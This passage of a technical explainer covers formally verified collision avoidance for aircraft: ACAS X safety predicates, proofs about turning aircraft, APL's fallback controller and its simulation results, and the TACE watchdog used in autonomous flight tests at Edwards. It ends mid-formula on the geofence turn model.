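which is negative at every time. The advisory fails. If the system instead orders 2,500 ft/min, and the pilot accelerates at g/3 or more, the same subtraction gives

−2t² + 41.7t − 181.

This is positive between its roots at about 6.2 s and 14.7 s. The whole window lies between those times, so the stronger climb is safe against anything the intruder does within its limit.

Cleaveland and colleagues' game would accept the weaker climb here because it requires only one safe response to exist, and the ownship can stay safe by pulling 3g/8 and continuing to accelerate. The envelope check has to hold for every compliant pilot, including the gentlest. That suits a system that advises people, but it makes the check harder to pass, especially over longer periods. In 20 s, an intruder whose only limit is a vertical acceleration of g/8 could end up anywhere within 800 ft of its starting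 altitude.

The complete predicate repeats the subtraction for each manoeuvre and each window. Within a window, the same aircraft must stay above the other, because swapping places would take it through the drum. The order may be different in a later window. The test compares two aircraft at a time, so an encounter with three or more becomes a set of pairs.

### Testing ACAS X when both aircraft have it

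Kouskoulas and colleagues used the predicate to examine advisories that ACAS X gives to two equipped aircraft, which was not possible with the earlier safe regions. They assumed that pilots respond 5 s after a first advisory and 3 s after later ones. Of 589,560 points from the table, 29,295 were counterexamples, and 3,301 of these produced an NMAC in the full ACAS X simulation.

In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were closing at only 10 to 200 ft/s. At 100 ft/s, an intruder can take 10 s to cross the drum, long enough for one aircraft to drift through the other's altitude. In one case, two aircraft flew nearly parallel paths, the ownship descending at 2,500 ft/min and the intruder at 8,500 ft/min. ACAS X told the ownship not to descend and the intruder to maintain its vertical speed, and they passed within 16 ft vertically. Letting the ownship keep descending and telling the intruder not to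 descend would have been safe. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the designers had made a wrong assumption about how long aircraft can stay close together, and reported that work on the final version was addressing the problem.

The evaluation covered only part of the table, and both aircraft flew straight as seen from above. The vertical proof also applies to turning aircraft, but only if the time windows come from outside the proof.

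### Why turns are harder than climbs

On a graph of height against time, the nominal trajectory of a climb is a parabola that becomes a straight line. If the horizontal closing speed is constant, the drum crosses the graph only once.

Seen from above, an aircraft turning left follows an arc of radius r. After a distance d along the arc, it has moved r sin(d/r) forward in its original direction and r(1 − cos(d/r)) to the left. It eventually leaves the arc and flies straight along the tangent. If an intruder is flying on a circle that crosses the first at two points, there may be two separate time windows in which the aircraft can meet. Kouskoulas and colleagues worked out an example in which the windows run from 11.2 to 20.7 s and from 43.5 to 53.0 s.

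As the drawing shows, an aircraft can reach a given point by turning tightly and then flying a long straight leg, by turning gently and arriving before the turn ends, or by any route in between. These routes differ in length, so the arrival time is uncertain even if the speed is known exactly. The climb proofs relied on algorithms that decide inequalities between polynomials, and those algorithms do not accept sines and cosines.

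### Safe regions for a turning uncrewed aircraft

Crewed airliners receive only vertical advisories, but the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft can also command turns. *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* (Adler and Jeannin, 2019) derives safe regions for fixed-wing aircraft that turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or 3 degrees per second for a hard turn. At 250 ft/s, the turn radii are about 9,500 and 4,800 ft.

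The unsafe region is the area that a disc around the aircraft sweeps out. It consists of half a disc at the start, a curved band along the arc, and a straight band after the aircraft leaves the turn. With a 500 ft disc and a turn of 40 degrees, a stationary obstacle directly ahead is clear if it is more than about 2,240 ft away (9 s of flying time) for the hard turn, or 3,130 ft (12.5 s) for the gentler one.

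Adler and Jeannin kept sines out of the proof by treating the sine and cosine of the current angle as two variables, s and c. As the aircraft flies around an arc of radius r at speed v, s changes at the rate cv/r and c at the rate −sv/r. These equations contain only products of variables, so KeYmaera X can handle them, and the test for whether the turn has reached its final angle becomes a condition on c.

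Adler and Jeannin proved the version of the region that refers to every point on the path. The proof that it matches the version a computer can evaluate, with its three cases, was still in progress when they published. Their model is also much simpler than the climb model. The obstacle doesn't move, and the aircraft starts its turn immediately, flies it at constant speed, and turns less than 90 degrees. They also point out that the uncrewed ACAS X specifies a turn rate but no final heading, which their region requires.

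### When can a turning aircraft reach a given place?

APL supplied the missing time windows. Kouskoulas, Machado and Genin published a Coq proof about uncertain turns in 2020, and *Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) extended it. In the model, the aircraft flies an arc and then a straight line. The arc's radius, the final heading and the speed are uncertain within bounds, and the speed may vary throughout the flight. APL later used the same turn model in its predictive geofence for flight tests.

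An aircraft arrives earliest at any point it can reach by flying the shortest permitted route at the highest speed, and latest by flying the longest route at the lowest speed. The proofs therefore need only two path lengths for each point. The team proved that, of two such routes to the same point, the one with the larger turn radius is longer. The shortest route therefore uses the smallest permitted radius, unless that would require a final heading outside the bounds, in which case the heading limit determines the route. Some points can be reached only during the initial turn, along a single arc.

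For example, an aircraft might turn toward a point 10,000 ft ahead and 10,000 ft to its left, with a turn radius between 4,800 and 9,500 ft and a final heading 45 to 90 degrees to the left. The route is about 14,600 ft with the tightest turn and 15,500 ft with the widest. At a speed between 230 and 270 ft/s, the aircraft would reach the point between 54 and 67 s from now. The Coq library also contains a proof that two aircraft can collide at a point only if their arrival intervals for that point overlap.

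A controller needs the earliest and latest collision times over the whole area where the aircraft's possible paths cross. Kouskoulas and colleagues model each aircraft's possible positions as a wave, with a front edge and a back edge, that spreads across the map. They divide the area into polygons, replace the exact edges with circles and lines that err on the safe side, and find when the two waves overlap in each polygon. They proved the bounds on the edges in Coq. The last step, which computes the overlap times from a short list of critical points, relies on informal geometric arguments, and they left its formal proof to future work. This leaves a gap in the verification, because the vertical predicate relies on the overlap times being correct.

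### Active corners

Both the climb and the turn proofs involved the tedious work of converting a region defined by a condition on every point of the path into cases that a computer can evaluate, and proving that the two versions are equal. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) automated this work for a convex polygon that moves along a known path without rotating.

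Seen from the side, the NMAC drum is a rectangle. As it moves up and to the right, its top-left and bottom-right corners trace the edges of the area it covers. These are the active corners, and which corners are active depends on the direction of travel. An obstacle is in danger if it lies between their paths. In the worked encounter, with a climb of 25 ft/s and a closing speed of 800 ft/s, these paths run about 116 ft above and below the path of the drum's centre, slightly more than the drum's half-height of 100 ft.

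Where a descending path levels off and starts to climb, the active corners change, and the flat underside of the rectangle briefly reaches lower than either corner path indicates. The method therefore also checks whether the obstacle lies inside the polygon at each such transition point. Without these "notches", it would classify some collisions as safe.

Kheterpal and colleagues proved on paper that the resulting formula is equivalent to the original definition, so it neither misses a collision nor reports a false one. Their program produced the fully symbolic ACAS X region in 0.57 s. Mathematica's general method for removing "every", called quantifier elimination, took 1.1 s. For the turning uncrewed aircraft, with a hexagon around the disc, the program needed 45 s, while Mathematica had not finished after more than 8 hours and was using over 100 GB of memory. Mathematica finished only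 one version of that problem, with numbers in place of all the symbols, and it returned a wrong answer after 40 minutes.

The method takes a single known path, so uncertainty in acceleration or turn radius has to be handled elsewhere. It failed on a hexagon following a longer symbolic path of arcs and lines because there were too many transition points. Its output also doesn't yet come with a machine-checkable proof, and Kheterpal and colleagues list automatic proof certificates in PVS as future work in their conference slides.

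### KeYmaera X or Coq?

The climb theorem fits into a few lines in KeYmaera X, and the built-in rules for hybrid systems make it possible to prove the theorem with an invariant, without solving the equations. In Coq, Kouskoulas and colleagues had to build the theory of vertical motion themselves, starting from Coq's library of real numbers. But Coq had mature tools for scripting proofs, which KeYmaera lacked at the time because it was between versions, and a logic that can handle trigonometric functions directly.

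Coq can also turn a proved computation into a program. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues used this feature in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* to extract functions that compute the worst-case vertical separation in an encounter.

Each tool relies on something it doesn't check. KeYmaera X checks the logical steps in a small core program, but the ACAS X proofs made with it also depend on Mathematica. The wrong answer that Kheterpal and colleagues got from Mathematica concerned a turning path, outside the polynomial problems it handles well. That result doesn't cast direct doubt on the climb theorems, but it shows that the solver can be wrong without warning. Coq's core also checks the arithmetic, so the proof doesn't depend on an outside solver. But anyone who runs an extracted program also has to trust the extraction and the compiler, and the theorem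 is about exact real numbers, whereas a flight computer rounds.

The proofs took a lot of work in both KeYmaera X and Coq. Kheterpal and colleagues estimate that the KeYmaera X proofs for ACAS X and for the turning aircraft each took hundreds of hours of human work, and their coauthor Jeannin worked on both. The Coq library for turns is about 40,000 lines long, and some of those lines prove facts that are obvious from a sketch. For example, a circle has two tangents from any point outside it, and an aircraft can follow only one of them without suddenly reversing direction. To prove this, Kouskoulas and colleagues had to define several versions of the arctangent, each with its jump in a different place, and show that at least one of them is continuous wherever they needed it.

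## How does a proof become a controller that intervenes only when it must?

By 2016 the APL team could list states in which ACAS X gave bad advice, but they still needed a way to correct it. Kouskoulas and colleagues remark that formal verification often finds problems without making it clear how to use the results to improve the system. They decided to build a controller from the safety predicate. They did the work in May 2016 with Run 14 of ACAS X, then the newest version, and published it in October 2019.

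The predicate only evaluates one planned sequence of manoeuvres and returns true or false. A controller also needs a set of sequences to try, a rule for when to intervene, and an action to take if the predicate is false for all of them. APL's rule is to leave the primary controller alone until the last moment when a verified manoeuvre is still available.

### Actions and plans

The smallest unit is an action primitive. Like a manoeuvre in the vertical proofs, it consists of a duration and bounds on how the vehicle may move during that time. The definition also applies beyond aircraft, and Kouskoulas and colleagues give the examples of a mobile robot accelerating to a target speed and a robot arm turning a joint at some minimum rate.

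An action plan is a finite sequence of primitives, the last of which has infinite duration. One plan in the ACAS X version is to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more for one second and then at 2,500 ft/min or more forever. The library has seven plans of one or two primitives each. Every plan leads to the strongest advisory in one direction and follows the FAA's rules on which advisories may follow which.

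The last action in a plan has no end time, so a controller that never finds a better plan can continue with the one it has. The aircraft is not expected to descend forever, but if a plan ended after 30 s, the proof would not cover what happens after that, and the controller might then have no safe manoeuvre left. Model predictive control, a common method that also compares candidate sequences and replans at every step, normally looks ahead only to a fixed horizon.

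The primitives in a plan set bounds instead of exact values, so the plan describes an envelope of trajectories, as in the vertical proofs, and the envelope usually widens with each step.

The APL model treats the vertical and horizontal motion of each aircraft as separate "actors", four in all. The controller influences only the ownship's vertical motion. The other three actors have behaviour models, which are like plans but with wide bounds. A scenario consists of one plan or behaviour model for each actor. For ACAS X, Kouskoulas and colleagues let the intruder accelerate vertically within limits and kept the horizontal motion of both aircraft straight and at constant speed, because they expected ACAS X to be at its safest in such encounters.

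Wide bounds can also represent what the controller doesn't know. A pilot's delay becomes a "pseudo-action" during which the aircraft may accelerate freely within limits. If the pilot may take 3 to 5 s to respond, the plan can contain 3 s of delay followed by a 2 s pseudo-action that permits both the delay behaviour and the response.

### What the predicate guarantees

Write Ψ(s, Σ) for the predicate applied to a current state s and a scenario Σ. The Coq theorem has this form:

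if Ψ(s, Σ) is true, then no flight that Σ permits from s has an NMAC at any time t > 0.

Ψ is the quadratic check from the vertical proofs, so a computer can evaluate it from the current values with a fixed number of arithmetic operations.

The controller also relies on the fact that if Ψ is true now and everyone keeps to the scenario for a few seconds, Ψ is still true for the new state and the rest of the scenario. A plan in progress therefore keeps its guarantee for as long as the assumptions hold. If a plan passed a second ago and fails now, some assumption about the sensors, the pilot or the intruder was wrong.

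The other property concerns the required separation, which is an input to the predicate and is 100 ft for an NMAC. A plan that guarantees 100 ft also guarantees 50 ft, so each plan has a largest separation it can guarantee. The controller can rank plans by that number even when none reaches 100 ft.

### Safeable, critical, unsafe and failed states

Jeannin and colleagues used "safeable" for an advisory that a later advisory can still correct, while Kouskoulas and colleagues apply it to the state of the whole encounter. Let T be the time between two checks, which is one second in ACAS X. A state is safeable if the library contains a plan for which the predicate is true of any permitted action for T seconds, followed by the pilot's delay and then the plan. In such a state, the primary controller can take any permitted action until the next check.

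A state is critical if no plan passes that test but at least one passes without the first T seconds, which means a safe plan exists but has to start now.

If no plan passes even when it starts immediately, the state is unsafe. The aircraft may still miss each other, usually in many possible ways, but no plan in the library guarantees it. In a failed state, a near mid-air collision has already happened or nothing can prevent it.

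The safeable and critical states together are close to what control theorists call a viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. The two can differ because the library is finite, and a state may count as unsafe only because the library lacks the right manoeuvre.

The safety argument goes from one check to the next. If the state is safeable, some plan will still pass at the next check whatever the primary controller does in the next second, so the next state is either safeable or critical. If it is safeable, the same reasoning applies again. If it is critical, the controller starts a plan that passes, and the predicate stays true for the rest of that plan. So at every check the controller has at least one proved plan that never runs out. The existence of such a plan serves the same purpose as the margin 2bd − v² did for the car and the wall.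 The Coq proofs that Kouskoulas and colleagues describe cover the predicate, but their argument about the repeated checks is in prose.

### The encounter from 16,000 ft

Two aircraft again fly level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 ft/s, but now start 16,000 ft apart. To keep the arithmetic short, the library contains only "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the intruder stays level, and the pilot flies level for 5 s before responding.

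The aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally after 15,500/800 = 19.4 s. After the order, the ownship needs about 10.6 s to gain 100 ft, of which 5 s is delay and 5.6 s is climbing. The order can therefore wait about 8.8 s. The controller checks once a second, so it may let a check pass without giving the order only up to 8.8 − 1 = 7.8 s, when the next check will still be early enough.

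Seven seconds into the encounter, 12.4 s remain. Waiting one more second and then climbing would take 11.6 s, so the state is safeable and the controller does nothing. At 8 s, 11.4 s remain, which is too little to wait again, so the state is critical and the controller orders the climb. The aircraft are then 9,600 ft apart. The pilot begins to climb at 13 s and has gained about 120 ft when the intruder comes within 500 ft. If the controller had ordered the climb at 9 s, the ownship would have gained only about 95 ft by then, resulting in an NMAC.

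At 9 s the controller must account for the order it gave a second earlier. There are 10.4 s left, and a new order with a new 5 s delay would take 10.6 s, so a controller that ignored the earlier order would classify the state as unsafe. But one second of the pilot's delay has already passed, and the climb now needs only 9.6 s. The program therefore tracks how long it has been following each plan and removes that much time from the start of the plan before testing it. It also records issued commands that have not yet affected the aircraft.

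With a full library, each check goes through these steps:

1. Test whether the state is safeable. If it is, pass on the primary controller's action unchanged and reset the counters.
2. Otherwise, find the action that each plan in the library requires at this moment, and test whether the plan is safe from here.
3. If the primary controller's action is the one that some safe plan requires, pass it on.
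4. If not, replace it with the action of a safe plan.
5. Update the counters and the record of commands.

Because of step 3, the controller doesn't override ACAS X in a critical state if ACAS X has already ordered a suitable climb. The method also allows several safety properties at once, and a plan then counts as safe only if it satisfies all of them.

Plans that begin the same way are interchangeable until they diverge. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min forever" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min for a second, then at 2,500 ft/min" start with the same instruction, so after one second the controller can still follow either plan, even if its priorities have changed and it now prefers the other one. Once the aircraft are far enough apart for the state to be safeable again, control returns to the primary controller.

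### How the pilot model changes the answer

This example assumes that the pilot flies level before responding. In the APL model, as in the earlier proofs for late pilots, the plan must work even if the pilot accelerates the wrong way for the whole delay. The safeable test makes the same assumption about its extra second. The table gives the time the climb needs under these assumptions for the same encounter at 16,000 ft, where 19.4 s remain.

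| Pilot's possible acceleration before responding | Time needed if ordered now | Time needed if ordered one second later | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (level flight) | 10.6 s | 11.6 s | Safeable |
| Up to g/6 | 18.4 s | 22.0 s | Critical |
| Up to g/3 | 29.7 s | 37.6 s | Unsafe |

The aircraft are in the same positions in every row. If the pilot is assumed to fly level, the controller can wait another 8 s. If the pilot may drift at g/6, it has to act at once, and at g/3 it has no guarantee at a distance of about 3 miles. An engineer who widens the pilot model to be careful therefore makes the controller intervene earlier, and past a certain point the proof no longer provides a guarantee.

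A better library recovers some of this. Suppose it also contains a plan to climb at 1,500 ft/min for one second and then at 2,500 ft/min, accelerating at g/3. If the pilot may drift at g/6, that plan needs 17.2 s even after waiting a second, so the state becomes safeable. If the pilot may drift at g/3, it needs 21.3 s even when ordered immediately, which is still too long.

### Why the primary controller can be a black box

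At each check, the fallback controller receives the state and the primary controller's current action, but not the reasons for that action or the primary's planned next action. To cover the second before the next check, it uses a pseudo-action that includes everything the primary might command, so the safeable test holds whichever command the primary chooses.

The safety argument is therefore the same whether the primary controller is a neural network, a lookup table with hundreds of millions of entries or a human pilot. Kouskoulas and colleagues had already treated the logic of ACAS X as opaque when they evaluated its table.

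The primary controller can be a black box, but the limits on its actions must be known. If it can command an acceleration that the pseudo-action does not include, a state that passed as safeable may turn out to be unsafe a second later. A primary with a very wide range of possible actions also makes the fallback controller intervene sooner, as an unpredictable pilot does, even if the primary never uses most of that range.

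### When no plan is safe

Under the model's assumptions, a controller that starts in a safeable or critical state never reaches an unsafe one. In practice, an intruder can appear late or a sensor can be wrong. The controller then chooses the plan with the largest guaranteed vertical separation, however small. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe this as the strongest safety guarantee available in the circumstances.

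Suppose the intruder first appears on the sensors at 8,000 ft, with 9.4 s left and a pilot who flies level for 5 s. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min" guarantees only about 70 ft of vertical separation. The controller instead picks the plan that strengthens to 2,500 ft/min after one second, which guarantees about 92 ft. That is still an NMAC, though very likely not a collision. A controller with only a yes-or-no test would have rejected both plans and had no basis for choosing between them. Because the aircraft are level with each other, descending would work equally well, and the program breaks the tie by taking the first plan on its list.

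The printed formula for this number takes the minimum of all the separations that a plan guarantees. That looks like a slip, because the minimum is the weakest guarantee, and both the description in words and the way the controller uses the number require the maximum.

In an unsafe state, the fallback maximises the worst-case separation, whereas the ACAS X table does something closer to minimising the probability of a collision. The fallback would therefore choose a plan that guarantees 40 ft and nearly always gives 50 ft over one that guarantees 30 ft and nearly always gives 500 ft. This is hard to avoid if the controller has no probabilities, but it makes the fallback a reasonable rule rather than a proved optimum.

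### From Coq to a running program

Kouskoulas and colleagues had earlier proved a predicate, a logical formula that is either true or false. For the controller, they rewrote it as a function that calculates the worst-case separation over a series of manoeuvres, and proved in Coq that the separation in any encounter within the model is never less than the number the function returns. They then used Coq's "Recursive Extraction" command to translate the function and everything it depends on into an ordinary programming language. This avoids rewriting the calculation by hand, which is a common way to introduce bugs into a verified design.

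The proof does not cover the extraction process, which makes intricate changes to the program. Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024) set out to verify that process in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, eight years after APL built its controller. Kouskoulas and colleagues also wrapped the proved functions in what they call a layer of glue, which handles events that the model does not allow. No theorem applies to those events, so only testing can show whether the glue works.

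### The controller inside ACAS X

APL tried the controller in two configurations. In one, it ran alone as a complete collision-avoidance system, and its program was much simpler and used much less memory than ACAS X. In the other, it worked with ACAS X through the "online costs", which are penalties that ACAS X adds to the table's scores in flight to account for things the table leaves out. The controller evaluated the possible advisories and increased the penalties for the unsafe ones, which required no other change to ACAS X.

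The second configuration is convenient but less strict than a switch between controllers. ACAS X still makes the final choice by adding up penalties, so the safety controller influences that choice only as much as its weight allows. The theorem applies to the combined system only if that weight is always large enough to prevent an advisory that fails the predicate.

### Simulations of the most dangerous encounters

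The first test used states from the earlier safety analysis in which ACAS X Run 14 gave advice that could result in an NMAC even if the pilot complied, although other advice would have guaranteed separation. For each state, Kouskoulas and colleagues simulated two aircraft approaching it at constant velocity, after which the ownship responded to the system's advisories. The comparison covers 12,109 such encounters.

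When the simulated sensors were as accurate as the proofs assumed, the safety controller's advice eliminated every near mid-air collision. The theorem predicts this, since every state in the set has at least one safe plan by construction. The result is mainly evidence that the program does what the proof requires, including the parts that the team did not extract from Coq.

They then added the sensor noise that the ACAS X developers had used to tune their system, but did not adjust the safety controller, which still assumed perfect sensors. ACAS X alone had a near mid-air collision in about 90% of the encounters. In the other 10%, other components of the system changed its behaviour enough to avoid one. Adding the safety controller reduced the rate to about 45%, and the safety controller alone had an even lower rate.

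The noise came mostly from the tracking module, which estimates the horizontal range between the aircraft. In one encounter the true range was shrinking smoothly while the estimate jumped, seeming to grow from 50 to 800 ft within seconds. The sensors measure the slant range, which is the direct distance between the aircraft, and the tracker calculates the horizontal range from that and the difference in altitude. If the intruder is 500 ft higher and the slant range is 510 ft, the horizontal range is √(510² − 500²), or about 100 ft. If the measured slant range is 20 ft too long, the result rises to about 176 ft. The calculation is least stable when one aircraft is almost directly above the other, which is when the timing of a climb matters most.

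A sudden increase in the estimated range makes the encounter look safer than it is, so a controller that relies on the estimate may relax its response at the wrong moment. Kouskoulas and colleagues doubt that any controller could ensure safety with such data. The tracker became more stable in later versions of ACAS X, partly in response to these findings, so the 45% figure applies to Run 14 and probably not to the FAA's current system.

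The drop from 90% to 45% is far too large to be chance in 12,109 encounters, but the team chose those encounters because ACAS X failed in them. The 90% therefore reflects that selection, and almost any competent alternative would have looked good by comparison. The set also leaves out states where ACAS X was right and the controller might have made things worse. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how often real aircraft on their way to a collision pass through states like these.

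The controller might have handled noise better if it had been designed to allow for it. The predicates can already allow for error in the intruder's altitude, but allowing for error in horizontal range would require a wider time window. If two aircraft are closing at 100 ft/s and the range may be wrong by 300 ft, the window grows by 3 s at each end, and the controller has to keep the aircraft apart vertically for all of it. It would therefore intervene earlier, and more states would have no safe plan. The paper has no simulation of this version, so the size of these effects is unknown.

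Improving safety in ACAS X often leads to more reversals, in which the system tells a pilot to climb and then to descend, or vice versa. Pilots understandably dislike them. In these selected encounters, the safety controller did not make reversals worse.

### 500,000 typical encounters

In the second test, APL ran 500,000 encounters that resemble ordinary traffic, again with the noisy tracker and a controller that assumed perfect sensors. APL based them on a statistical model, built from radar data, that can generate any number of encounters (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008, *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*). *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) had already used the model to assess an upgrade to TCAS.

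| System | Probability of NMAC per encounter | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 2.78 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0228 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ACAS X | 1.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0250 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ACAS X with safety controller | 1.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0230 × 10⁻⁴ |

Kouskoulas and colleagues report this as an improvement of 3.6% over ACAS X. The difference is 0.06 × 10⁻⁴, or six NMACs in a million encounters. If the standard deviations describe the uncertainty of each average, and the runs were independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.0250² + 0.0230²) × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.034 × 10⁻⁴. The improvement is about 1.8 times that uncertainty. If the two systems were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in thirteen. By the same calculation, the gap between TCAS and ACAS X is more than 30 times its uncertainty.

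The evidence could be stronger than this if both systems flew the same 500,000 encounters, because much of the random variation would then cancel out, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did. It also doesn't explain why the reported deviations are so small. Simply counting NMACs would give about 85 for ACAS X and 82 with the safety controller, a difference of three, and a count of 85 is uncertain by about 9. The reported deviation is roughly seven times smaller, presumably because the simulation sampled close encounters more often and weighted the results to compensate.

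So the 3.6% is weak evidence of an improvement, but the results are fairly good evidence against harm, since under the same assumptions they would be hard to reconcile with an increase in NMACs of more than about 1%. Harm was a real possibility because a controller that prevents collisions in rare encounters could easily have made common ones more dangerous, especially when its sensors were noisier than it was designed for.

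The test can't measure the benefit in the dangerous states because the encounter model produces too few of them. Kouskoulas and colleagues present this as a weakness of the standard evaluation, which can miss a dangerous part of the state space altogether. A rough calculation supports them. If the controller halves the NMACs in the dangerous states and has no effect elsewhere, a total reduction of 3.6% would mean that about 7% of the NMACs with ACAS X come from those states. Given the uncertainty in the 3.6%, the share could range from almost nothing to about 15%.

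For the typical encounters, the paper reports only NMAC probabilities, not how many additional advisories pilots would receive. The team expected that the system would need further development and tests of whether pilots would accept it before actual use.

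## How was the method used to test autonomous aircraft safely?

APL reported only simulation results for its ACAS X controller. A fallback controller was easier to fly in tests of autonomous aircraft. On an uncrewed aircraft, software flies the recovery manoeuvre, so there is no 5 s pilot delay, which made the earlier examples so demanding, and no crew has to put up with an unnecessary takeover. Test ranges also urgently needed a fallback controller, because software being tested a few miles from public airspace may behave in ways its developers did not foresee.

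APL already had a system for such tests, called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments). TACE first flew in 2014, without machine-checked proofs. In 2021, APL's verification researchers published a formally verified geofence, a virtual boundary that an aircraft must not cross.

### A watchdog between the autonomy and the autopilot

Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015) explain in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* why ordinary flight testing does not suit autonomous aircraft. Testers normally compare the system's response in each condition with a written requirement, but an autonomous aircraft works out its responses in flight, and there are too many possible conditions and responses to list. Since testers can't predict the aircraft's behaviour, they need a way to limit it.

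The aircraft carries two layers of software. The autopilot keeps it flying and steers it to waypoints, and the autonomy chooses the waypoints. The watchdog, TACE's monitoring and override component, sits between them. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and orientation and compares them with constraints that the test director sets before the flight. Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe four kinds:

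- boundaries, both around the test area and around no-go zones inside it
- a minimum distance from other aircraft
- limits of the aircraft itself, such as a maximum bank angle
- loss of the radio link to the ground.

The director also chooses the response to each violation in advance. Range staff can add or move a no-go zone during the flight.

When the aircraft breaks a constraint, the watchdog cuts the autonomy off from the autopilot and sends its own commands. The aircraft usually flies to a safe place chosen beforehand and circles there while the test director decides whether to resume, repeat the scenario with changes or move on to the next one. A human pilot can also take over at any time through the aircraft's own radio link. APL's ACAS X controller, by contrast, hands control back automatically as soon as waiting is safe again.

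The watchdog receives information about its surroundings over a wireless link from the ground station. If the link fails, the watchdog may no longer have the current positions of other aircraft, which is a good reason to treat a lost link as a violation in itself. The watchdog runs on board, so it can still bring the aircraft back. Scheidt and colleagues also built the link to send safety messages first, so even when it is congested, an emergency stop waits for at most one telemetry or sensor message to finish.

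At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the engineers ran the autonomy and the watchdog on separate Raspberry Pi computers, so that a crash in the autonomy software could not stop the watchdog. Many commercial drones run their geofence on the autopilot's own computer, where one fault can disable both. The TACE watchdog still relies on telemetry from the aircraft it monitors, so if the aircraft's navigation is off by 500 ft, the watchdog's distance to the fence is also off by 500 ft.

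TACE also controls what the autonomy perceives. It can add simulated aircraft, targets and sensor readings to the real ones, a technique that military testers call live-virtual-constructive simulation. A real aircraft can fly in formation with a simulated wingman, and testers can trigger risky behaviour in the autonomy without endangering a second aircraft.

### Ten scenarios at Edwards

The first flights used a small research aircraft at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in 2014 and 2015. The team designed scenarios that would make the autonomy break a constraint, to see whether the watchdog responded. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range then adopted only the geofence function, as an aid for operators on the ground.

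The Edwards tests used the Lynx, a small hand-launched aircraft. Lutz and colleagues report ten scenarios of increasing difficulty, which covered all four kinds of constraint. In one, two Lynx aircraft searched an area for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found the vehicle, it sent the position to the other, which flew over to help track it and came too close to the first. Both watchdogs then ended the tracking task and sent the aircraft to different loiter points.

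Lutz and colleagues describe the tests as a success that brought TACE to technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. They do not report the distances at which the watchdogs intervened or how far any aircraft strayed past a limit. Ten scripted scenarios are also weak evidence of reliability. Even ten random trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

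In February 2019, the Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force, the Edwards unit responsible for such aircraft, flew the Lynx with TACE for three days. Thuloweit (2019) reports in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* that the aircraft turned back towards its safe area as it approached a virtual border and that it tracked a simulated vehicle without human commands. The word "first" in the headline is hard to reconcile with the ten scenarios that Lutz and colleagues described in 2018. Perhaps APL led the earlier flights and the unit counted only its own.

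On 25 July 2019, the same unit flew TACE on a jet about 12 ft long that could reach 250 knots, whereas the Lynx had flown at 30. In *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, Casem quotes the unit's chief engineer, Jeff Jessen, who called TACE a safety net for later tests of air combat manoeuvres. The plan was to let the autonomy fly the aircraft out of bounds and have TACE bring it back to a safe point. The flight was part of Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) programme to develop autonomy for uncrewed aircraft, and the unit intended to move on to full-size aircraft. Casem writes that "proven algorithms" keep the aircraft within bounds, but "proven" probably means well tested, because nothing connects these flights with a machine-checked proof.

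In August 2023, Johns Hopkins APL announced that it would also supply TACE as the watchdog for Autonomy Prime, a programme in which AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, tests companies' autonomy software quickly and cheaply. APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* also describes this role in the future tense. Neither reports a flight or a takeover in the programme, so the Edwards flights remain the best public evidence of how TACE performs.

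### Why a fixed-wing aircraft needs prediction

The early watchdog design reacted to violations after they happened. *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) gives an example in which a boundary violation begins when the aircraft is on or beyond the edge of a box. The watchdog then switches from the autonomy to a path planner, which flies the aircraft back inside.

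This may be good enough for a slow aircraft. An aircraft at speed v with sideways acceleration a turns in a circle of radius v²/a. In a level turn with a 45-degree bank, a equals gravity, about 32 ft/s². A Lynx at 30 knots has a turn radius of about 80 ft, so if it crosses the fence at a right angle and turns at once, it goes about 80 ft past the fence. The jet at 250 knots is about 8 times as fast and has a turn radius of about 5,500 ft, about 70 times as large, so it would go more than a mile past the fence.

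A small multirotor drone can stay inside the fence by braking and hovering. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it flies in a circle that fits within the fence instead. The watchdog has to start the turn while there is still room for the circle, which is about 11,000 ft across for the jet.

The simplest remedy is to draw a second fence far enough inside the real one and react when the aircraft crosses it. But a fixed buffer has to be wide enough for an aircraft flying straight at the fence, even when the aircraft is heading elsewhere. The jet needs 6,160 ft to turn away, including its roll into the turn, and a buffer that wide would leave 28% of a square range 5 miles on a side for testing. With prediction, a jet flying parallel to the fence and 1,000 ft from it can carry on, because it can still turn away.

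### The turn model in the verified geofence

APL's earlier proofs about turns assumed that the aircraft follows a circular arc from the first moment. A real aircraft has to roll into its bank first, and it keeps moving towards the fence while it rolls. The 2021 geofence model generalises the circular arc by letting the sideways (centripetal) acceleration change linearly with time.

Suppose the aircraft flies at a constant speed v, its sideways acceleration is now a₀, and that acceleration changes at a rate j. After t seconds its heading has changed by

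θ(t) = (a₀t + jt²/2)/v,

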